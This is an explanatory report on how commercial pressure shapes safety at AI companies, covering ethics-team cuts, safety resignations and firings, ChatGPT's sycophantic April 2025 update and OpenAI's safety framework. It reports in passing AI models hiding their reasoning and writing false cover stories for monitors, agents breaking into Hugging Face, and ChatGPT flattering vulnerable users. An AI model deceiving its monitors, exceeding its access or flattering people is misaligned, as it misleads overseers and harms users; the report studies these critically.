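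Staff still face pressure to launch quickly. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper about practitioners who don't see responsible AI as their concern, cites a large body of research in which leaders frequently resisted people who argued for more responsible technology. It also cites studies in which fast, profit-driven work discouraged practitioners from trying. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising concerns about fairness. If they give up, their company will record fewer objections and may conclude that its products have become safer.

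These studies are better at describing what it is like to object than at showing how often companies wrongly dismiss a warning. The 106 interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues had an average of 27 participants each, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Only nine included anyone from Asia. Interviewees also give one side of a disagreement. A product manager who was at the same meeting as an ethics specialist might remember that the specialist couldn't say who would be harmed.

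### Ethics teams at Google and Microsoft

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that the models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from the web and wrote so fluently that readers would think the models understood what they wrote. Google already used a language model in its search engine, its main source of income.

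Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for doing so and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had sent it for review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers submitted that late. If so, the company applied a stricter standard to a paper that criticised an important technology.

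Dean's scientific objection had some substance. In 2021 he and other Google researchers calculated that an emissions estimate repeated in the paper was about 88 times too high for Google's own work. But such an error is a reason to correct a paper, and scientists usually settle these disputes in print. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of taking confidential documents from the company.

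Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's principles to products. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left seven, and Microsoft cut the rest in March 2023 during layoffs of 10,000 people. Platformer obtained a recording of the 2022 meeting where John Montgomery, a vice-president, explained the reorganisation. He said the pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very, very high". This is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, because it is an executive's own explanation for shrinking an ethics team.

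Before the final cut, the team had warned that Microsoft's new image generator could imitate living artists. Its memo argued that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand, which is the kind of restatement the interview studies describe. According to Platformer, Microsoft released the tool in test countries without any of the safeguards the team had proposed. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. The company also kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole firm, and said it was spending more on responsible AI overall. A company can hire more people to write rules while getting rid of those who argued with designers about particular products, so both accounts could be true.

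### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI was growing quickly, and the promise did not cover computing power it secured later. If its computing power tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

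OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time. Lawfare quoted his complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune later reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the share of computing power it was promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

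Lawfare went further than the evidence when it argued that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman had returned within days, so a power struggle may also explain why Sutskever left. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Still, the team wasn't a high priority, since it had to plead for a share it had been promised.

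More staff followed them out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left earlier that year, told Fortune that by August resignations had cut the group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, from about 30 people to about 16. We can't tell how unusual that was without knowing how many people left OpenAI's other research teams in the same months. Some of those who left went to competitors. John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work, joined Anthropic in August, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines.

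In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He had led a team that advised on how the company and society should prepare for more capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial. In April 2025 OpenAI's head of preparedness, who was responsible for its work on catastrophic risks, stepped down from that role. In February 2026 the company broke up its mission alignment team, a small group that promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. It called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist.

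A company may have good reasons to break up a safety team. Specialists who work alongside engineers hear about problems earlier than a separate group does, and a separate group can lead everyone else to feel that safety isn't their job. But Ali and colleagues found that staff also lose the contacts they need to get anything done with each reorganisation. Outsiders could judge these changes better if companies disclosed whether the specialists kept their budget and whether anyone could still delay a launch.

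### The resignations of 2026

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI in February as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that she gave her reasons in a New York Times essay that compared OpenAI's mistakes with Facebook's. She objected that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and that an advertising business would give OpenAI a growing incentive to break its own rules for using this information. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from answers, not to give conversations to advertisers, and to show no ads near sensitive subjects such as health.

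Hitzig predicted that OpenAI would reclassify a risk but did not report that it had already done so. Facebook's history makes the prediction plausible, although OpenAI's rules at the time treated manipulation through ads as a danger. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example that an outsider could check.

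In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon said the companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Neither company immediately responded to the agency's request for comment, but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

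Coxon gave a more measured account in an interview with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what would come next, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people there justify going faster. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere. He still held shares in OpenAI, though he criticised that company just as harshly.

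David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care it needs. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

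Robinson's complaint closely matches what the interview studies found about launches, although he worked on far more powerful systems. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The week his essay appeared, the company also cancelled the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests, so it did not always put launch dates ahead of safety.

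### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Bot Mutiny, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the alleged recipient was an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The three had helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

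A week later the researchers denied the accusation in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and that they feared the company would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and, in the same article, denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

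Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Any company that stores dangerous models needs to control its secrets, and safety researchers can leak them as easily as anyone else. But AI safety research often depends on discussing work with people at other organisations, so a firm can turn a normal part of the job into misconduct by enforcing a rule more strictly than before. It would help to know whether OpenAI had tolerated similar exchanges on less embarrassing subjects. Even if the dismissals were fair, other staff may become more cautious, because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs but haven't seen the evidence against them.

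### People who leave and people who stay

Resignations are a poor guide to what most staff believe, because readers remember the people who leave with a public warning. If only one in a hundred of a company's 5,000 employees thinks management is reckless, 50 people might still resign and write an essay, and journalists will report on them and not on the other 4,950. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) contrasts the public warnings of February 2026 with the bland notes in which people usually announce a new job.

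Other pressures keep criticism from becoming public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company dropped it. Other critics may stay because they think they can do more good from inside.

Some employees who stay at AI companies share the concerns of those who leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the risk and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Associated Press counted two current Anthropic employees who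 replied to Coxon in agreement, so at least some staff there felt able to voice their concerns.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree mainly about what one company could achieve by stopping. Coxon says researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a company's decision to exist. The argument may be correct, and someone can accept it without being greedy. But it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and employees at every competitor can use it at the same time.

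### What staff told Axios

In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, not only on people who had quit. The sources said many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

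Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether companies should keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but a company could still profit by using such a model to build other products. A model that escapes control can also do damage from inside the company.

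Staff who knew about the models told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees also thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These warnings are serious, but the sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree. The warnings also concern decisions that executives had yet to make. There is better evidence from April 2025, when OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT despite its own testers' doubts.

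An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

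## Why did ChatGPT's flattery not count as a safety problem before release?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers thought the new model behaved oddly. The model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users, even when doing so is misleading or bad for them, **sycophancy**. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured it.

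Two detailed accounts of the decision agree on most of what happened. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's own explanation, published a week after the release.

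### The argument over Replika

OpenAI's staff had already argued about emotional attachment to chatbots in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Outside developers could then build products on OpenAI's language model, including Replika, an app that let people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

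Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

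OpenAI therefore did treat the danger as a legitimate risk, at a time when acting on it probably cost little. But the rule it wrote was about sexual content, so it didn't cover a chatbot that was merely warm, attentive and available at all hours. Krueger, whose concern was broader, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky in itself, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

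### Return visits as a measure of success

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 to develop products that made money, and by 2025 he was head of ChatGPT. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

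OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". They often do, but people may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them, and the company can't distinguish between these reasons by counting visits.

### How HH won the user test

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

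Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people. OpenAI believes something like this happened when several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

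Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if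 a Slack channel didn't count as a formal flag. The label mattered because OpenAI had a written rule about sycophancy but none about models that felt slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose whether to trust good test results or what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the new version of the model, HH, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

| Signal before the release | How OpenAI handled it | Effect on the launch |
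|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious users, answers about suicide and health | Safety evaluation | Could block it |
| Invented facts and deception | Mainly a way to track progress | Didn't usually block it |
| Testers' sense that HH was "off" | Vibe check | OpenAI overruled it |
| Users' ratings and return visits | A/B test | Counted in favour |
| Distress in users' conversations | Nobody searched for it | None |

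The tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly checked whether a malicious person could use the model to do harm. They weren't designed to catch sycophancy, where the person at risk is the user, who has asked for nothing forbidden and may be enjoying the conversation. Investigators monitoring ChatGPT conversations looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. Some caution about looking for these is reasonable, since it means searching people's most private conversations. But OpenAI had already received a warning in March, when users wrote to Sam Altman that ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had and revealed mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it.

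Companies have some reason to prefer measurements to hunches, because testers are sometimes wrong and stopping a release over any vague unease would slow product improvements. But OpenAI could have tested this hunch. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used. The brief also notes that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing that month, and had dropped mass manipulation from its safety framework ten days before HH. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to test for flattery.

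Neither account quotes anyone at OpenAI giving revenue as a reason to release HH. Commercial pressure seems to have acted earlier, when the company chose what to measure. By April it had measured how often people came back to HH, but not how much HH flattered them.

### Back to a version that also flattered

OpenAI finished releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law describes a worse exchange, in which a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

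Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began replacing HH with GG, a version from late March. If OpenAI had cared only about return visits, it would have been slower to give up HH, which had just won on that measure. But GG flattered people too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", much as GM had classed the Cobalt's stalls as an annoyance. OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

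OpenAI's public description of the problem changed within the week. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference", which made flattery sound partly like a matter of taste. On 2 May the company wrote that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was hard to quantify.

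The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Journalists collected the cases one by one, and nobody can say how many of the people would have fallen ill without a chatbot.

### What the study with MIT found

By then OpenAI had some evidence of its own. In May 2024 it demonstrated a ChatGPT voice that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. That autumn OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month.

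The voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations were also more emotional, and some included pet names or discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

Heavy use may have made these people lonelier, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly assign people to heavy or light use, and ideally others to no use. The study also took place months before GG and HH, so it did not test the more flattering versions. And it was far too small to detect rare harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI later estimated, a group of 981 people has about an even chance of including none of them.

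The safety researchers suggested ChatGPT should nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that three employees said some colleagues doubted the study because of its size and loose design. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

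Those criticisms of the study were partly right, but a reminder to take a break is a simple precaution that users can ignore, so it shouldn't need much proof. OpenAI released HH in April based on a small A/B test, which was good evidence that people liked HH but didn't measure whether it was good for them. OpenAI seems to have required stronger evidence for a feature that would shorten sessions than for one that brought people back.

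### GPT-5 and the published figures

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less readily and pushed back against delusions. The company also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, added break reminders, and alerted parents if their children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves.

Outsiders confirmed some of the improvement. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists and found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than the model it replaced. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises but weak when people said they felt addicted to chatbots. It may simply be hard to train a chatbot to respond well to that, but fixing this problem would also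 reduce use more directly than fixing the others.

OpenAI then published an estimate, based on a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Altman's earlier phrase, "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", describes the same numbers equally accurately.

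Some of these people would have had symptoms anyway, so 560,000 isn't a count of people whom ChatGPT made ill. The figures also describe users of the safer model, so they can't show what happened in the spring. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Still, few companies publish an estimate like this about their own product, and OpenAI could not have made one without checking for these symptoms.

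### Code Orange

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

The memo is much more direct evidence of commercial pressure than anything in the accounts of HH. As the Times describes it, the memo contained no instruction to bring back flattery or weaken a safeguard. But staff now had ten or eleven weeks to get more people to return to ChatGPT, and they had recently learned that flattery had that effect.

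In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", which made warmth a user preference. That suits most people, who can enjoy a friendly chatbot without harm, but the people most at risk from a chatbot that always agrees with them may be the most likely to choose one.

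Altman also planned to let adults have erotic conversations, ending the ban that dated from the Replika dispute. In November 2025 the Times reported that this would happen soon, and that OpenAI would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. The argument that adults should decide for themselves had failed in 2021, when the product belonged to another company. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, which gives it another reason to want users to visit often.

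OpenAI continued its safety work. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, where Vasan had pointed out a weakness. It also announces a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. So OpenAI kept the risk in its higher category after Code Orange, while looking for other ways to make the chatbot more appealing.

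OpenAI's reviewers had no test for flattery that could block a release. Meta's 2025 chatbot rules explicitly allowed romantic conversations with children, and its reviewers had approved them, so a better test would not have helped. Still, Zuckerberg's reported complaint about boring bots resembles Turley's worry that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. ChatGPT had periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

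In court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its argument that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. His history makes it harder to establish what caused his death. The 100 prompts are a weaker defence than they first seem, because they mean the software repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued.

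Seven more suits followed in November 2025, some over people who, according to the complaints, had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). A California court later coordinated many of the cases into one proceeding. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the California judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

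States have sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight others in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The suits also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. Employees' accounts to the Times support a weaker charge, that OpenAI rewarded answers people liked and released the result despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

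The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*. If the lawyers obtain OpenAI's internal records, they may be able to establish who authorised the April update, a question Georgetown Law raised in July 2025.

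## Which dangers count under AI companies' safety frameworks?

OpenAI published a new edition of its safety framework ten days before it released HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT. The framework's list of dangers did not include flattery and no longer included persuasion. A listed danger can delay a launch, but whether an unlisted one does depends on any other rules and tests the company has.

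### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a danger a "Tracked Category" if it meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the AI's ability to severe harm.
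2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could plausibly reach the scale in the definition.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with those culprits, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

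OpenAI drew partly on a framework that Meta had published shortly before.

For each tracked danger, OpenAI sets two **capability thresholds**, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological weapons, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs them during development. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

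OpenAI has a second list, called "Research Categories", where it can put dangers that might become severe but don't yet meet the criteria. It promises to study these dangers but sets no High or Critical threshold for them.

### What moved in April 2025

OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, had four main categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second version rearranged them:

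| Danger | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Research |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
| AI that speeds up AI research ("self-improvement") | Part of model autonomy | Tracked |
| Acting alone for long periods; copying itself and surviving | Part of model autonomy | Research |
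| Underperforming on tests on purpose; undermining safeguards | No category of their own | Research |

OpenAI said it moved nuclear weapons to the lower list because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. A company can therefore stop tracking even a very serious danger because it can't test for it. Google faces the same obstacles and still lists nuclear and radiological threats.

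Some of the changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category and thresholds, even though the company badly wants faster AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by a critic who calls the company very untrustworthy on safety, welcomed the new attention to models that might misbehave while OpenAI's own staff use them. The critic was also glad that OpenAI dropped "unknown unknowns", the first version's category for dangers nobody had thought of yet, saying that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

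The second version was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI first rated a model Critical, for its hacking ability. By then the company was planning a third. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was still "working on a framework" for its new training safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The rewrite followed a break-in and a model unusually good at hacking, so it gives little reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

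### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI would no longer assess a model's power to persuade or manipulate before releasing it, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its guidelines for how models should behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

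Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues", but offered no evidence about its motives. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them.

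Other specialists thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion. An AI safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping someone make a weapon. Talking people out of their beliefs can even be good for them, and researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. The critic who reviewed the new framework also agreed, which carries some weight because he had no wish to defend the company. He was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less so about their power to change people's views, which OpenAI's category had focused on.

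### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and didn't publish an assessment against each criterion. Outsiders can attempt that assessment using studies that OpenAI did not have in April 2025.

Persuasion is a *plausible* cause of severe harm. During an epidemic, for example, a model could persuade many people not to get vaccinated, and thousands could die.

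Whether the danger from AI persuasion is *measurable* depends on what a test has to show. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's agreement with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed after a text conversation with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a control group who chatted about something non-political, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

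Researchers can measure persuasion well, but OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track severe harm, and a shift in an opinion survey is far from severe harm. The participants had also chosen to take online surveys, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently.

The definition of *severe* excludes much of what people fear about persuasion. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a manipulated election wouldn't qualify unless it led to one of these. Persuasion could still decide a close vote. If a campaign got a tenth of voters to have a conversation like those in the study just before a referendum, and each of them became 13 points more supportive, average support among all voters would rise by 1.3 points. But the typical conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk for that long without being paid.

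OpenAI's *net new* criterion also covers old harms that become cheaper, larger or possible for more people to cause. OpenAI already reads it this way for biological weapons, since its High threshold concerns novices making threats that experts can make today. On the same reading, persuasion meets the criterion, even though propaganda is ancient. The fundraisers in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. An AI can hold the same conversation for much less, and with millions of people at once. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran experiments with 19,145 people and found that models from four companies persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements.

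Persuasion fits the last criterion, *instantaneous or irremediable*, least well, because it works slowly and its effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Warnings can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice telling people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) showed people the chatbot's instructions before they talked to it. This reduced the persuasive effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 political issues, whereas a simple label did little.

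A dishonest campaign wouldn't publish its instructions, though, and an election result stands even if voters later return to their old views. Someone who has changed their mind also has little reason to look for a remedy. These objections become stronger as models improve. OpenAI's first framework reserved the Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and a public warning might not do much against such a model.

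OpenAI therefore had a fair case for leaving persuasion off its main list, based on the severity and irremediability criteria. Its case for also leaving persuasion off the research list was weaker, since that list is for dangers that aren't yet severe or well understood. Keeping persuasion on either list might still not have stopped HH, because a persuasion test measures whether a model changes people's minds, and HH agreed with whatever users already thought.

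### Other companies and the European code

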